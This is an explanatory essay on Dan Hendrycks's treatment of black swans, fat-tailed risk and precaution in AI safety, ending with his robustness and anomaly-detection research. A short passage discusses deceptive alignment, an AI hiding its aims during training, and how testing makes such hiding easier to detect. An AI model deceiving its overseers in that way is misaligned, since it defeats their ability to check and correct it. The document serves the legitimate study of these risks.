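# Dan Hendrycks on black swans and unknown unknowns in AI safety

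## What Hendrycks means by tail events, black swans and unknown unknowns

Dan Hendrycks is a machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organisation concerned with risks from artificial intelligence. Part of his writing deals with how to prepare for harms from AI that nobody has yet foreseen. He takes much of his vocabulary from safety engineering and much of the rest from Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader whose 2007 book *The Black Swan* popularised that term for rare and momentous surprises.

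Hendrycks explains these ideas in three texts. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), written with Nicholas Carlini of Google, John Schulman of OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley, proposes problems for machine-learning researchers to work on. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), written with Mazeika, is a guide for safety researchers and uses definitions from hazard analysis, an engineering discipline. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024, though the print edition is dated 2025) gives the fullest treatment. It is a textbook for advanced undergraduates, postgraduates and interested outsiders, and most of the definitions below come from its chapter on safety engineering.

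### Risk and tail events

A hazard is a source of danger with the potential to cause harm. How much risk it poses depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, so the textbook's basic equation multiplies the two and adds up the results for every hazard a system faces:

Risk = Σ P(hazard) × severity(hazard)

Here P stands for probability and Σ for the sum over all hazards. Hendrycks illustrates the multiplication with volcanoes. A volcano that erupts often in an uninhabited region poses little risk, and so does a dormant one beside a city, because one of the factors is small in each case. He applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that showing a system could do something catastrophic does not establish a high risk without an estimate of how likely the system is to do it.

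Tail events are rare and have a very large impact. Hendrycks's examples are the financial crisis of 2007–2008, the COVID-19 pandemic, the Internet and ChatGPT, which gained 100 million users in two months. Tail events can be good or mixed, like the last two, and can take decades to unfold, like the Internet. Tail risk is the risk of a harmful tail event. Some of these harmful events have never happened in human history, such as a solar storm strong enough to knock out the power grid.

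A pair of graphs in the textbook shows why such events matter so much to the risk equation. The first plots many small events, mostly with impacts between 0 and 10, with a median of 3 and a mean of 4. The second adds one event with an impact of 10,000, which raises the mean to 14 but leaves the median at about 3. These figures imply roughly a thousand events in the data. In the risk equation, the large event therefore contributes 10 (a probability of one in a thousand times a severity of 10,000), while all the others together contribute 4. Someone who had seen only the small events would have estimated the average at less than a third of its new value.

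Whether this can happen depends on the distribution, meaning the way values spread across cases. Human heights are thin-tailed. Nobody is 100 metres tall, and the tallest tenth of a crowd accounts for little more than a tenth of its total height. Book sales, earthquake magnitudes and word frequencies are long-tailed. Most books sell a handful of copies and a few sell millions, so a few cases make up most of the total and a guess about the next case can be wrong by orders of magnitude. Hendrycks calls this contrast a caricature because many real distributions fall in between.

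Taleb makes the same distinction with a thought experiment in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). If two randomly chosen people have a combined height of 4.1 metres, the most likely explanation is that both are very tall, at about 2.05 metres each. If two people have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely split is closer to $35,999,000 and $1,000 than to $18 million each. Extreme totals come from several unusual cases together when the distribution is thin-tailed, whereas a single case produces them when it is long-tailed.

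Long tails often arise when the parts of a system are connected. An exercise in *Tail Events and Black Swans*, a page on the AI Safety Book website, compares shark attacks with forest fires. A shark usually cannot attack many people at once, so no single attack dominates the total. Fire spreads from tree to tree, so one fire can grow larger than a great many others combined.

Hendrycks writes in his textbook, without giving a source, that the top 1% of music artists earn around 77% of all artists' revenue. A short calculation from this figure estimates how long the tail is. This calculation, which is not Hendrycks's own, assumes that revenues follow a Pareto distribution, the standard model of a long tail, in which the share of artists earning more than x falls in proportion to x^(−a). The smaller the exponent a, the longer the tail. The average revenue of artists above any threshold is a/(a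 − 1) times that threshold, so the top fraction q of artists earns q^(1 − 1/a) of the total. Setting q to 0.01 and the share to 0.77 gives an exponent of about 1.06.

That is close to 1, and at an exponent of 1 or below the distribution has no finite mean. Taleb (2020) gives about 1.13 for the "80/20" pattern, in which a fifth of the people hold four-fifths of the total (the formula above gives 1.16), so music would be more lopsided. If the Pareto shape held all the way up, the top one in ten thousand artists would take some 59% of the money. Real revenues may well not follow the curve that closely, and the exponent is only as accurate as the 77% figure it is calculated from.

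### Black swans and the four kinds of knowledge

Europeans once used "black swan" to mean something impossible, because every swan they knew of was white. In 1697, Dutch explorers found black swans in Australia. For Hendrycks, the story shows how a single observation can overturn a theory that fitted all the earlier evidence. His working definition of black swans is tail events that are "largely unpredictable to most people", so a tail event that people expect is not a black swan.

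*Quantifying the Unexpected* (De Marzo, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2022) lists three parts of Taleb's definition of a black swan: the event is unexpected and unpredictable, it has a great impact, and people try to explain it after it has occurred. Hendrycks keeps the first two and treats the third as a common consequence, remarking that people with a better model often find the warning signs in hindsight. His main change is to add the phrase "to most people", which causes most of the problems discussed below.

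In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues distinguished these terms less carefully, using "Black Swan", "long tail" and "unknown unknowns" almost interchangeably. Their examples of long-tail events included a traffic officer holding a stop sign upside down. A driverless car may mishandle this rare sight, but it would be hard to call it a black swan under the textbook's definition, because the researchers had thought of it.

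The textbook relates black swans to four categories of knowledge: known knowns, known unknowns, unknown knowns and unknown unknowns. In each name, the first word refers to awareness and the second to understanding. Hendrycks explains the categories using the example of a student taking an exam.

| Category | Is the student aware of it? | Does the student understand it? | In the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
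| Known known | Yes | Yes | Regular questions that the student can solve |
| Known unknown | Yes | No | Regular questions that the student has not learned to solve reliably |
| Unknown known | No | Yes | A topic the student never revised but can answer anyway |
| Unknown unknown | No | No | Hard questions on a topic the student has never met |

Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the wording famous at a Pentagon press briefing in early 2002, which he recounts in *Known and Unknown*. He named known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns, but not unknown knowns. Hendrycks equates black swans with tail events that are unknown unknowns. A student can revise a topic they know is a weak spot, but won't know to revise one they have never heard of.

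His other illustration is a turkey. People feed it, house it and keep predators away, and every day adds to its evidence that they wish it well. Then they take it to the slaughterhouse. Nothing in the turkey's experience suggested this would happen, so a risk estimate based on that experience would have been low. The slaughter was a black swan for the turkey but not for the people, who had planned it from the start. An event is therefore a black swan only relative to somebody's knowledge, and any definition has to specify whose knowledge it means.

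### Whether COVID-19 was a black swan

Hendrycks says that whether an event is a black swan depends on what most people know. A great earthquake in California is a tail event but not a black swan, because people know that "the big one" will probably come and that they need to prepare, even though nobody knows when it will happen. He considers the 2008 financial crisis a black swan because most people, including most financial experts, did not predict it, though a few people with knowledge of finance did. He also considers COVID-19 one, although epidemiologists had warned several governments for years that they were poorly prepared for a pandemic.

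The earthquake and pandemic examples seem to differ little. Seismologists know roughly what to expect in California but not when, and epidemiologists knew about as much about pandemics before 2020. The examples differ only in how many people outside these fields had the danger in mind, and Hendrycks offers no measure of that for either.

Taleb rejected the label for COVID-19. "It was not a black swan. It was a white swan," he told Bloomberg Television at the end of March 2020, as quoted in Mothership's *Black Swan author Nassim Taleb says Covid-19 pandemic not Black Swan event* (2020). He added that the September 11 attacks definitely were one. He complained to The New Yorker, in *The Pandemic Isn’t a Black Swan*, that his term had become "a cliché for any bad thing that surprises us". A few months later Taleb explained that some events have stable, well-known properties and still resist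 prediction, a point he thought readers had misunderstood. Statisticians can know that pandemics have an extremely long tail without being able to forecast the date or death toll of the next one, and that inability does not make it a black swan.

Others were just as strict. The economist John Kay reserves the term for events that nobody could have imagined, as distinct from improbable ones, and in *Coronavirus* (2020) he put the pandemic in neither class. Glenn McGillivray warned in The Conversation that "if next to everything is a black swan, then nothing is". But those who use the term strictly disagree about which events qualify. The Harvard economist Frankel, in *Black Swans Like COVID-19 are Forecastable*, accepts the term for the pandemic, the American housing crash and September 11, but argues that all three were known unknowns because knowledgeable analysts were aware that such things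 could happen. If Frankel is right about September 11, Taleb's own standard example of a black swan does not meet the strict definition.

Frankel's wording also points to a tension in Hendrycks's textbook, which says that black swans are unknown unknowns and that COVID-19 was a black swan. The pandemic was already a known unknown to epidemiologists, so both claims can be true only if "unknown" means unknown to most people.

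Hendrycks mentions a stricter definition, under which a black swan is an unknown unknown for everybody and impossible to anticipate, but sets it aside because the looser one is more practical. The rest of his discussion makes it fairly clear what he means by that. If some people can see a black swan coming, others can learn of it from them, which would be impossible under the strict definition. He describes exercises for turning black swans into known unknowns. He also thinks AI is in this situation. Specialists already discuss dangers such as a "flash war", in which automated weapons escalate a conflict too fast for people to intervene, but few others have heard of them, and he wants policymakers to know.

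I should not be surprised, then, that the looser definition suits his purpose.

The choice has a drawback, because an event that most people failed to predict and an event that nobody could have imagined call for different remedies. In the first case, someone has already foreseen the danger, and the task is to get the warning to people who can act on it and make them listen. A government can buy masks before a pandemic, for example, because epidemiologists have told it to. In the second case, no expert can say what to prepare for, so only general measures are possible, such as keeping spare capacity and being able to notice quickly when something odd is happening. COVID-19 is good evidence that institutions neglect warnings, but poor evidence about dangers no one has warned of. Hendrycks is concerned with those dangers too, since he expects that AI may bring black swans "that no one has yet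 imagined".

Santoli and Siebenbrunner (2018) prove in *An ontological investigation of unimaginable events* that, under mild assumptions, some unimaginable events must occur, so no computational model of decisions under uncertainty can take account of everything that happens. The proof doesn't show how often such events occur or how large they are. It gives a reason to doubt that any list of hazards is complete, but it doesn't settle how much anyone should spend on the hazards missing from the list.

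### Changed circumstances and mistaken perceptions

Behind the quarrel over the name lies a disagreement about where black swans come from. De Marzo and colleagues hold that the world has to change. They study quantities that follow a long-tailed distribution up to some ceiling, which they estimate from past data, and they score each new record by how far it exceeds the old one:

Blackness = (new event − old record) / (estimated ceiling − old record)

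An event that scores between 0 and 1 is a grey swan, larger than anything before it but within the estimated range, while one that scores above 1 is a black swan. Before March 1974, the data on air disasters suggested a maximum of about two hundred deaths. Then the crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 981 killed 346 people. Airlines had begun to fly wide-body aircraft, which carry about twice as many passengers, so the maximum had risen before any accident revealed it. By this measure, a long-tailed distribution that doesn't change can produce only grey swans.

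The method has the advantage of not relying on opinion, but it gives odd results where data are scarce. A pandemic would have to kill more than five billion people to qualify as a black swan, because too few pandemics are on record to establish a lower ceiling. Hendrycks uses the term very differently, counting an event well inside the known range as a black swan if most people had not been thinking about it.

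Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, a paper for the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, dispute the claim that the world must change. They argue that black swans can also arise in an unchanging environment, from people's misperception of how likely an event is and how much it would cost. They work with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward for each. One version of the model represents the real world and another the world as people perceive it. A combination of state and action is a black swan of their kind if it meets two conditions:

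- its true probability is above zero but below some small threshold, while people perceive it as impossible;
- its true reward is negative and lower than the perceived reward by more than a large fixed amount, so that people badly underrate the loss.

From this they derive that, as the agent gathers more experience, its estimates converge on the world as it perceives it. More experience does not close the gap between the perceived world and the real one unless the agent's perception improves. The turkey fits this account better than the other. Its circumstances never changed, since the farmer meant to slaughter it from the first day, and more days of good feeding would only have strengthened its mistaken belief.

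Flight 981 is a reason to watch for changes in the surroundings, such as a new size of aircraft, that make old records a bad guide, while the misperception account is a reason to check what people have dismissed. The misperception account does not settle the dispute over the unimaginable, though, because its model treats a state that people cannot perceive as one to which they give a probability of zero. The model therefore does not distinguish a danger that someone considered and ruled out from one that nobody thought of.

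The paper's leading example is also weaker than its mathematics. Lee and colleagues point to Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in 2008, and argue that over its last 72 hours only investors' perception of it changed. But a bank that depends on borrowed money needs its lenders' confidence, so a change in their beliefs is a change in the bank's circumstances. People also don't always dismiss rare losses. In the paper's own insurance example, they pay 15 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000, an expected loss of only 10.

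## Why he argues for acting before the risks can be measured

The risk equation requires a probability and a severity for every hazard. Hendrycks doubts that anyone can estimate either for the rarest dangers of AI, but he argues in his textbook that people should still prepare for them. He starts from statistics and ends with a claim about who should bear the burden of proof before a dangerous technology is used.

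### Averages that settle slowly or never

If someone measures strangers one after another and recalculates their average height each time, the average soon barely changes. This is an example of the law of large numbers, by which the average of a set of observations approaches the true mean as the set grows. Hendrycks plots the same exercise for net worth, where one very rich person can multiply the average many times over. He writes that the law still holds there, but the average takes much longer to settle.

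The number of observations needed to estimate the average of a long-tailed quantity reliably depends on its Pareto exponent. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, calculated how many would make that average as reliable as the average of 30 observations from a normal distribution, the thin-tailed bell curve. The answer is 543 for an exponent of 3 and more than a billion for the 80/20 pattern. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, put the 80/20 figure at 10^14, a hundred thousand times as many. The two estimates differ too much for either to be treated as exact, but nobody will ever have records of even a billion pandemics or AI disasters.

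Small samples from fat-tailed distributions also tend to underestimate the mean. Taleb notes in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that 92% of the observations in an 80/20 distribution lie below the true mean. A sample of ten therefore has a 43% chance of containing no observation as large as the mean.

Some long-tailed distributions have no finite mean. The classic example is a game in which a casino tosses a coin until it lands tails. The casino pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible length adds $1 to the expected payout (a half times $2, a quarter times $4), and the length has no limit, so the expected payout is infinite. The average payout over many games never settles. A Pareto distribution also has an infinite mean when its exponent is 1 or less, and *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) lists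 many real cases. The estimated exponents are 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents and from cyber incidents, and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta.

Although real losses are finite because the world has only so much money, Chen and Wang argue that these models still fit the data better in many cases, and that capping them can give varying or misleading results. In the coin game, the expected payout is $21 if the casino can pay at most about a million dollars, and $41 if the limit is a trillion. Calculating the average therefore requires knowing the largest possible loss, and past records are a poor guide to that.

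Hendrycks says that potential black swans make the usual statistical tools "useless in practice". That claim is too strong for long-tailed risks in general. Pandemics are hard to forecast, but when Taleb and his co-authors drew nine random selections of 30 from a list of 72 historical pandemics, they got similar estimates of the tail exponent each time. Dutch engineers use related methods to build dykes for sea levels higher than any on record. But these methods need a history of extreme events, and there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so Hendrycks's pessimism fits AI better than it fits pandemics.

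### Whether anyone can put a probability on the unforeseen

Cost-benefit analysis multiplies each possible gain or loss by its probability and adds up the results. Hendrycks shows how fragile this can be with a lottery that nearly always pays $15 but occasionally costs the player $10,000. If the chance of losing is 0.1%, the expected value is positive:

0.999 × $15 − 0.001 × $10,000 = +$4.985

At 0.3% it is negative:

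0.997 × $15 − 0.003 × $10,000 = −$15.045

The break-even point is close to 0.15%. Hendrycks concludes that this kind of analysis makes no sense when people cannot be sure their probabilities are accurate. He thinks AI may be such a case, with a high probability of benefits and a low probability of disaster that cannot be calculated.

Errors of this size are easy to make. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, describes a machine that fails only if two safety valves both fail. Each valve has a 1 in 500 chance of failing in a given year. Multiplying these chances gives 1 in 250,000, which is correct only if the failures are independent. If the same poor maintenance always disables both valves, the chance is 1 in 500.

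The model behind a probability can also be wrong. In an interview with Aviva Investors (2020), John Kay recalled that the finance chief of Goldman Sachs had described "25-standard deviation moves" on several days in a row during the financial crisis. In a normal distribution, one such day is all but impossible. Kay argued that the figure described the bank's model, and that nobody knew how likely the model was to be true. Even a small chance that a model is wrong can raise the overall risk far above the original estimate. Suppose a model puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and if it is wrong, the chance of disaster is 1%. The overall chance is then about 1 in 10,000.

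But small errors in the probability change the lottery decision only near the break-even point, and Hendrycks picked probabilities on either side of it. A player who knows only that the chance of losing is between 0.2% and 2% should refuse, and one who knows it is below 0.1% can expect to gain. Rough estimates can settle many decisions in this way, though they have to cover severity as well as probability. If the loss were $100,000, the break-even point would fall to 0.015%. When the possible loss is human extinction, almost any probability makes the expected loss outweigh the gain, and the result depends mainly on the number someone chose to put in.

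The wiki entry *Black Swans* on LessWrong, a forum much concerned with AI risk, raises the more basic objection that anyone who lets the plausibility of a black swan affect a decision is in effect assigning it a probability. For example, a player who cares only about average winnings and turns down the lottery is acting as if the chance of losing were above 0.15%. The economist Milton Friedman held a similar view. Kay (2016), in *Radical uncertainty*, quotes him as saying that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event".

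Kay thinks Friedman was wrong because some events cannot be imagined beforehand, so he separates unimagined events from improbable ones. In 1976, Friedman could not have estimated the chance that someone would invent the smartphone, since a description of one would have made no sense to him. When a reader asked Kay which black swans were most likely in the next five years, he thought the question missed the point completely.

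Kay later extended the argument to events that people can imagine. In *Radical Uncertainty*, King and Kay say that before 2020 pandemics were likely, but nobody knew enough to put a probability on a virus emerging from Wuhan in December 2019. This example is less convincing than the smartphone example, because a government deciding how many masks to store needs to know the chance of a serious pandemic, not the city or month in which it will start.

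People can still put a rough probability on "something that nobody has listed", and Hendrycks allows for this. It is harder to know which choice such a possibility favors. Hansson points out that building a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark might, through some unforeseeable chain of events, lead to nuclear war, but so might deciding not to build it, and there is no reason to worry more about one than the other. He contrasts this with releasing a genetically altered earthworm that would replace the common one. Even if scientists had answered every specific worry, releasing the worm would involve much more uncertainty than leaving the soil alone. Unforeseen dangers can therefore count in a decision without a precise probability, as long as there is reason to expect more of them from one option.

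Even a correct average can mislead, and Hendrycks repeats the adage that nobody should walk across a river just because it is four feet deep on average. The same problem arises when someone plays his lottery repeatedly. At a 0.1% chance of losing, every play has a positive expected value, but a player with $10,000 in savings needs 667 wins to double them and has a 49% chance of losing the $10,000 on the way. Taleb and colleagues reject ordinary cost-benefit analysis for Russian roulette because a player who dies cannot make up the loss in later rounds.

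### Waiting for more information

When risk estimates are poor, the problem may get worse while we wait for better ones. Waiting will always bring more knowledge, so the argument for delay can block action at every stage. Hansson (2004), in *Fallacies of risk*, gave the name "delay fallacy" to the argument that we should make no decision now because we will know more if we wait. The climate scientist Curry (2013) reprinted much of his explanation.

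Hendrycks thinks waiting is often sensible under thin tails, where new observations are informative and no single event can do much damage. Under long tails, most new observations are ordinary cases that reveal little about the extremes. If a disaster strikes once a century on average, five more years of waiting have a 95% chance of showing nothing, and otherwise the new information is the disaster itself. The first disaster may also leave no chance to apply what it taught. A commenter on a LessWrong essay about long tails recalls Knight Capital, a large share-trading firm that accidentally connected a program for generating random test orders to the real market in August 2012. Staff fixed the problem in about 45 minutes, but the firm was already ruined.

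Hendrycks argues against letting accidents happen and then fixing the causes. The action he wants now is largely investment in research on making AI systems robust, monitoring them and controlling them. Such research differs from waiting because researchers can look for a failure in the laboratory before it happens in the world.

In *What's Hard About Long Tails?* (2020), Wentworth argues that this approach cannot work. The essay describes a fire insurer with monthly revenue of $2.5 million that pays claims of around N million dollars once every N^1.5 months, or about $5 million once a year and $25 million once a decade. After every big fire, the insurer finds a way to prevent that sort of fire. Within a few decades, the yearly and ten-yearly fires have almost gone, and so have the warnings they gave. Wentworth says the expected loss is still infinite, because the very largest fires were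 always the problem.

These frequencies don't support Wentworth's conclusion. If claims of at least N million dollars come once every N^1.5 months, the exponent is 1.5 and the mean is finite. Claims average about $3 million a month, and those above $25 million account for only a fifth of that. Preventing all the smaller claims would make the insurer profitable. Wentworth's conclusion requires an exponent of 1 or less, like those Chen and Wang list for nuclear accidents. How far people can rely on trial and error therefore depends on how long the tail is, and nobody knows that for AI.

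Delay also does harm when the tail event would have been good. The Internet is one of Hendrycks's examples of a tail event, and a government that had held it back until someone ruled out every catastrophic use would still be holding it back. The argument "Don't deploy this yet, because we will know more later" has the same form as the delay fallacy. Curry remarks that each of Hansson's fallacies has a converse, and Hendrycks warns against rushing into remedies such as spraying sulphur particles into the atmosphere to counter climate change.

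The argument against waiting is strongest when early action requires little sacrifice compared with the harm it might prevent. Safety research easily meets that condition, because if the danger never materialises, only some money and researchers' time are lost. Holding back a useful product is a greater sacrifice and needs a stronger case.

### What a quiet record shows

Discussing hazards that have not yet caused harm, Hendrycks writes that finding no evidence of a risk of black swans "is not evidence that there is no risk". He makes a better statement a few pages later, where he says that absence of evidence is evidence of absence only if we would expect some evidence to have turned up by now.

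Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows the difference. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has a certain hazard, which would show itself with probability q each year if it existed. After n years without any sign of it, the probability becomes:

P(hazard) = 0.1 × (1 − q)^n / [0.1 × (1 − q)^n + 0.9]

If q is 50%, three quiet years reduce the engineer's suspicion from 10% to 1.4%. If q is 5%, they reduce it only to 8.7%, and getting down to 1.4% would take about 41 quiet years. Contrary to the first statement, quiet years are evidence of safety in both cases, but very weak evidence in the second.

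Hendrycks's example is deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training because it is hiding other aims. Present models might be incapable of this even if later ones are capable of it. In that case q, the chance that the hazard would have been seen if it existed, is zero for now, and any number of years without an incident should leave the engineer's view of future models unchanged. Deliberate testing raises q, because failing to find a hazard is more reassuring when the search would probably have found it.

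The formula gives no basis for the initial 10%. Hendrycks's general reasons for suspicion are that AI is new and complex, and that its use could link many parts of society so that one failure sets off others. Much the same was true of the early Internet. These reasons justify looking for hazards, but they do not show how likely a catastrophe is.

### Precautions that seem wasted

If people take precautions and no disaster follows, they may decide that the precautions were a waste. Hendrycks calls this the preparedness paradox. For example, an epidemiologist who predicts many deaths may prompt people to wash their hands and avoid crowds, and the lower death toll makes the prediction look foolish. Taleb and colleagues complained of this in July 2020, when people were saying that COVID-19 had killed "only" 640,000. That figure did not show what would have happened without any action, because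 nearly every affected place had acted against the disease.

The same reasoning could excuse any precaution, because supporters could always credit the precaution with preventing a disaster that never came. Hansson describes a case in which taking a precaution would have kept people from discovering that it was unnecessary. In 1969, a letter in *Nature* warned against producing polywater, a supposed new form of water that might convert all the natural water on Earth and destroy life. Scientists soon showed that polywater did not exist. If they had followed the warning, nobody would have repeated the experiments, and people might still believe in polywater.

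Some claims about precautions can be checked, for instance by comparing places that acted with similar places that didn't, or by testing a safeguard against a simulated failure. Where that is impossible, there has to be some other way of deciding which fears deserve attention. Taleb and colleagues limit their demand for precaution to systemic risks that multiply, as infections do and car accidents don't. Hansson proposes four informal criteria for taking unknown dangers seriously:

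- one option involves much more uncertainty than the other, as with the earthworm;
- the phenomenon is new and untested;
- its effects have no known limits in space or time;
- it interferes with a complex system in balance, which may be impossible to restore.

Releasing a powerful new AI model meets the second criterion most clearly. It is less clear whether it meets the first, because withholding a model also has uncertain consequences, especially if a less careful competitor would release a similar one. Whether it meets the third depends on how the developer releases the model. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers but cannot recall one that people have downloaded. These criteria would support precautions against some AI systems and not others, which makes them more useful than a general appeal to the preparedness paradox.

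### Evidence of safety

Near the end of the chapter, Hendrycks paraphrases Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, as saying that people should need evidence that a gun is safe before playing Russian roulette, rather than evidence that it is loaded before refusing. Taleb and colleagues also put the burden of proof on those who claim safety in matters of survival, at least where risks are systemic and multiply. Hansson defends this by arguing that scientists generally worry more about announcing an effect that isn't real than about missing one that is, but with a possibly toxic chemical, missing a real effect is often the worse mistake.

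Comparing AI to Russian roulette makes the demand for evidence of safety look easier than it is. AI offers large benefits, while the game offers almost none, and nobody can inspect a model as thoroughly as a player can check a gun by opening it. Hendrycks admits that where black swans are possible, evidence of safety "might be impossible to find".

Such risks can sometimes be assessed in advance. Physicists once feared that powerful particle accelerators might create a new phase of matter that would swallow the Earth. According to Hansson, they dismissed the fear because particles from space with the same or higher energies already strike the planet constantly. AI has no such natural record, and building one through trials takes a long time. To be 95% confident that the chance of losing Hendrycks's lottery is below its break-even point, a player would need about 2,000 plays in a row without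 a loss. That is tolerable when a loss costs $10,000, but no one can run such a trial when a single failure would be irreversible.

Taken literally, the demand would rule out every powerful new AI system, along with its benefits. Hendrycks does not go that far. He says caution "might mean not prematurely deploying them on a large scale", but does not specify what would count as premature. His argument is easier to apply if the evidence required depends on how much harm a release could do. A developer would need less evidence to let a few hundred people use a model that it can withdraw at any time than to publish the model for anyone to download. The smaller release would also provide some of the evidence for a larger one, though it could not reveal a hazard that appears only when millions of people use the model or many AI systems interact.

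## Making AI systems withstand and detect the unexpected

Hendrycks wants researchers to find failures in the laboratory before they happen in the world, and much of his technical work has that aim. Some of it concerns robustness (keeping a system working when something unusual happens), and the rest concerns anomaly detection (noticing that something unusual is happening). In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Safety*, Hendrycks (2022) describes these as the "dual problems" of withstanding change and detecting it.

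### The 2021 programme

Hendrycks and colleagues put robustness to black swans and tail risks first in their 2021 list of unsolved problems. They begin with the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements and set off a feedback loop that wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. The systems both caused an extreme event and failed to cope with it.

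Their other main example is the stop sign. A driverless car must stop at one that is tilted, half hidden or made of LEDs, but ignore one on someone's shirt, on the side of a bus, on an open gate or on the raised arm of a toll booth. Each of these cases is rare, but there are a great many of them, and a single mistake can kill.

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that collecting more data is not enough, because models trained on Internet data and petabytes of driving data still fail in rare road situations. More driving reveals more of these situations, but not all of them. For example, if one occurs once in a billion miles, a fleet that records 100 million miles has a 90% chance of never encountering it.

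They also think that matching human performance would not be enough, because the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 showed how badly groups of people cope with extreme events. They expect future AI systems to work in larger and more connected environments, where feedback loops could produce more extreme events than any seen so far.

A stop sign on a shirt is a strange input to one system, whereas the Flash Crash came from many systems reacting to one another. The 2021 proposals cover both kinds of problem. Researchers would build stress tests, including some that people find hard, to discover where systems break. They would simulate worlds in which sudden shocks permanently change what follows, or in which a system's own actions alter its surroundings. They would also create strange training examples that would be hard to collect. Systems would keep learning in use, since nobody can anticipate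 everything, although this would let attackers corrupt them with bad data.

Some of the tests would look for "competent errors", in which a system skilfully does the wrong thing. For example, an automated assistant might be able to pay for a flight with a credit card but book one to the wrong destination.

This kind of error is central to Hendrycks's view of existential risk. He and his co-authors mostly left that view implicit in 2021 to avoid putting off machine-learning researchers. He was more open in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, where he argued that a powerful system pursuing a goal might become unreliable in a novel or extreme situation and start "heavily optimizing the wrong thing". He doubted that systems would automatically become reliable as they became more capable. Computers could already read typical handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test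 set, but nobody had built a classifier that was reliable on atypical ones.

The digit example supports only part of this argument. It shows that a system can be excellent on ordinary inputs and poor on strange ones, but not that it would keep pursuing a wrong goal effectively, which is what would make the failure catastrophic. A system that merely stops working in strange conditions is much less dangerous.

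### Corrupted photographs and fractals

Hendrycks had begun building stress tests before he wrote the 2021 programme. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which is based on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's test photographs at five levels of severity. The models they tested had learned only from clean photographs.

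Some corruptions are harder than others, so they compared each model with AlexNet, an early image-recognition network:

Corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities)

They multiplied this by 100 and averaged it over the 15 corruptions, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, scored 76.7, which means its error rate on corrupted photographs was about 23% below AlexNet's. On clean photographs, its error rate was 45% lower (23.9% against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much corruption raised each network's error rate above its own rate on clean photographs. On that measure, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet, so the newer networks did better on corrupted photographs mainly because they were more accurate overall.

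In *PixMix*, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) tried the proposal to train on strange artificial data. They collected 14,230 fractals from an art website and 4,700 pictures that strongly activate particular units in neural networks. Their program blends each training photograph up to four times, each time with either one of these images or an altered copy of the photograph. The label stays the same, so the model must learn that a bird covered in fractal patterns is still a bird. Fractals have a complex structure that random noise lacks, although noise would also make the photographs harder to recognize.

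The table compares PixMix with standard training on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories.

| Measure on CIFAR-100 | Standard training | PixMix |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on corrupted images | 50.0% | 30.5% |
| Predictions that flip between slightly different versions of an image | 10.7% | 5.7% |
| Error rate on images that an attacker has subtly altered | 96.8% | 92.9% |
| Anomaly detection score (50 is chance, 100 is perfect) | 77.7 | 89.3 |

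The improvement on corrupted images is impressive because the fractals did not resemble the blur, snow and fog in the test. Training with one kind of unusual image helped the model handle another, which is what preparation for unforeseen events requires. But the model still got almost a third of the corrupted images wrong, and attackers fooled it nearly every time. On the larger ImageNet photographs, the same attack reduced the accuracy of every method to zero.

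### How a detector recognises the unfamiliar

A detector only has to flag a strange input so that a person can look at it or the system can switch to a cautious fallback. It does not have to handle the input correctly, which makes detection attractive for hazards that nobody has identified.

The simplest method uses a classifier's own output. For each image, a classifier gives every category it knows a probability, and these add up to 1. If it gives "dog" 99%, the image probably resembles its training data. If no category gets more than 20%, the image may be something new. Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed this as a baseline in 2016, with the score:

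Anomaly score = −(highest probability given to any category)

The system raises an alarm when the score passes a chosen threshold. But neural networks often give high probabilities to images unlike anything in their training data.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, addressed this by also training the classifier on a large and varied collection of unrelated images. For these outliers, the training pushes the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all the categories. It does this by minimising:

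(classification error on familiar images) + λ × (departure from an even spread on outliers)

The weight λ, which was 0.5 for images, determines how much the outliers count. The test anomalies came from different collections than the outliers, so the classifier could not have memorised them. For example, a classifier trained to read house numbers learned to flag emojis even though its outliers were natural photographs. Variety in the outliers seems to matter, since a classifier given images distorted with noise as outliers memorised the noise and got no better at detecting new anomalies.

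They then set the threshold to catch 95% of anomalies and counted false alarms. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, Outlier Exposure reduced the share of ordinary images that raised an alarm from 34.9% to 9.5%. For Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories, the share fell from 66.3% to 14.0%. For CIFAR-100, it fell less, from 62.7% to 38.5%.

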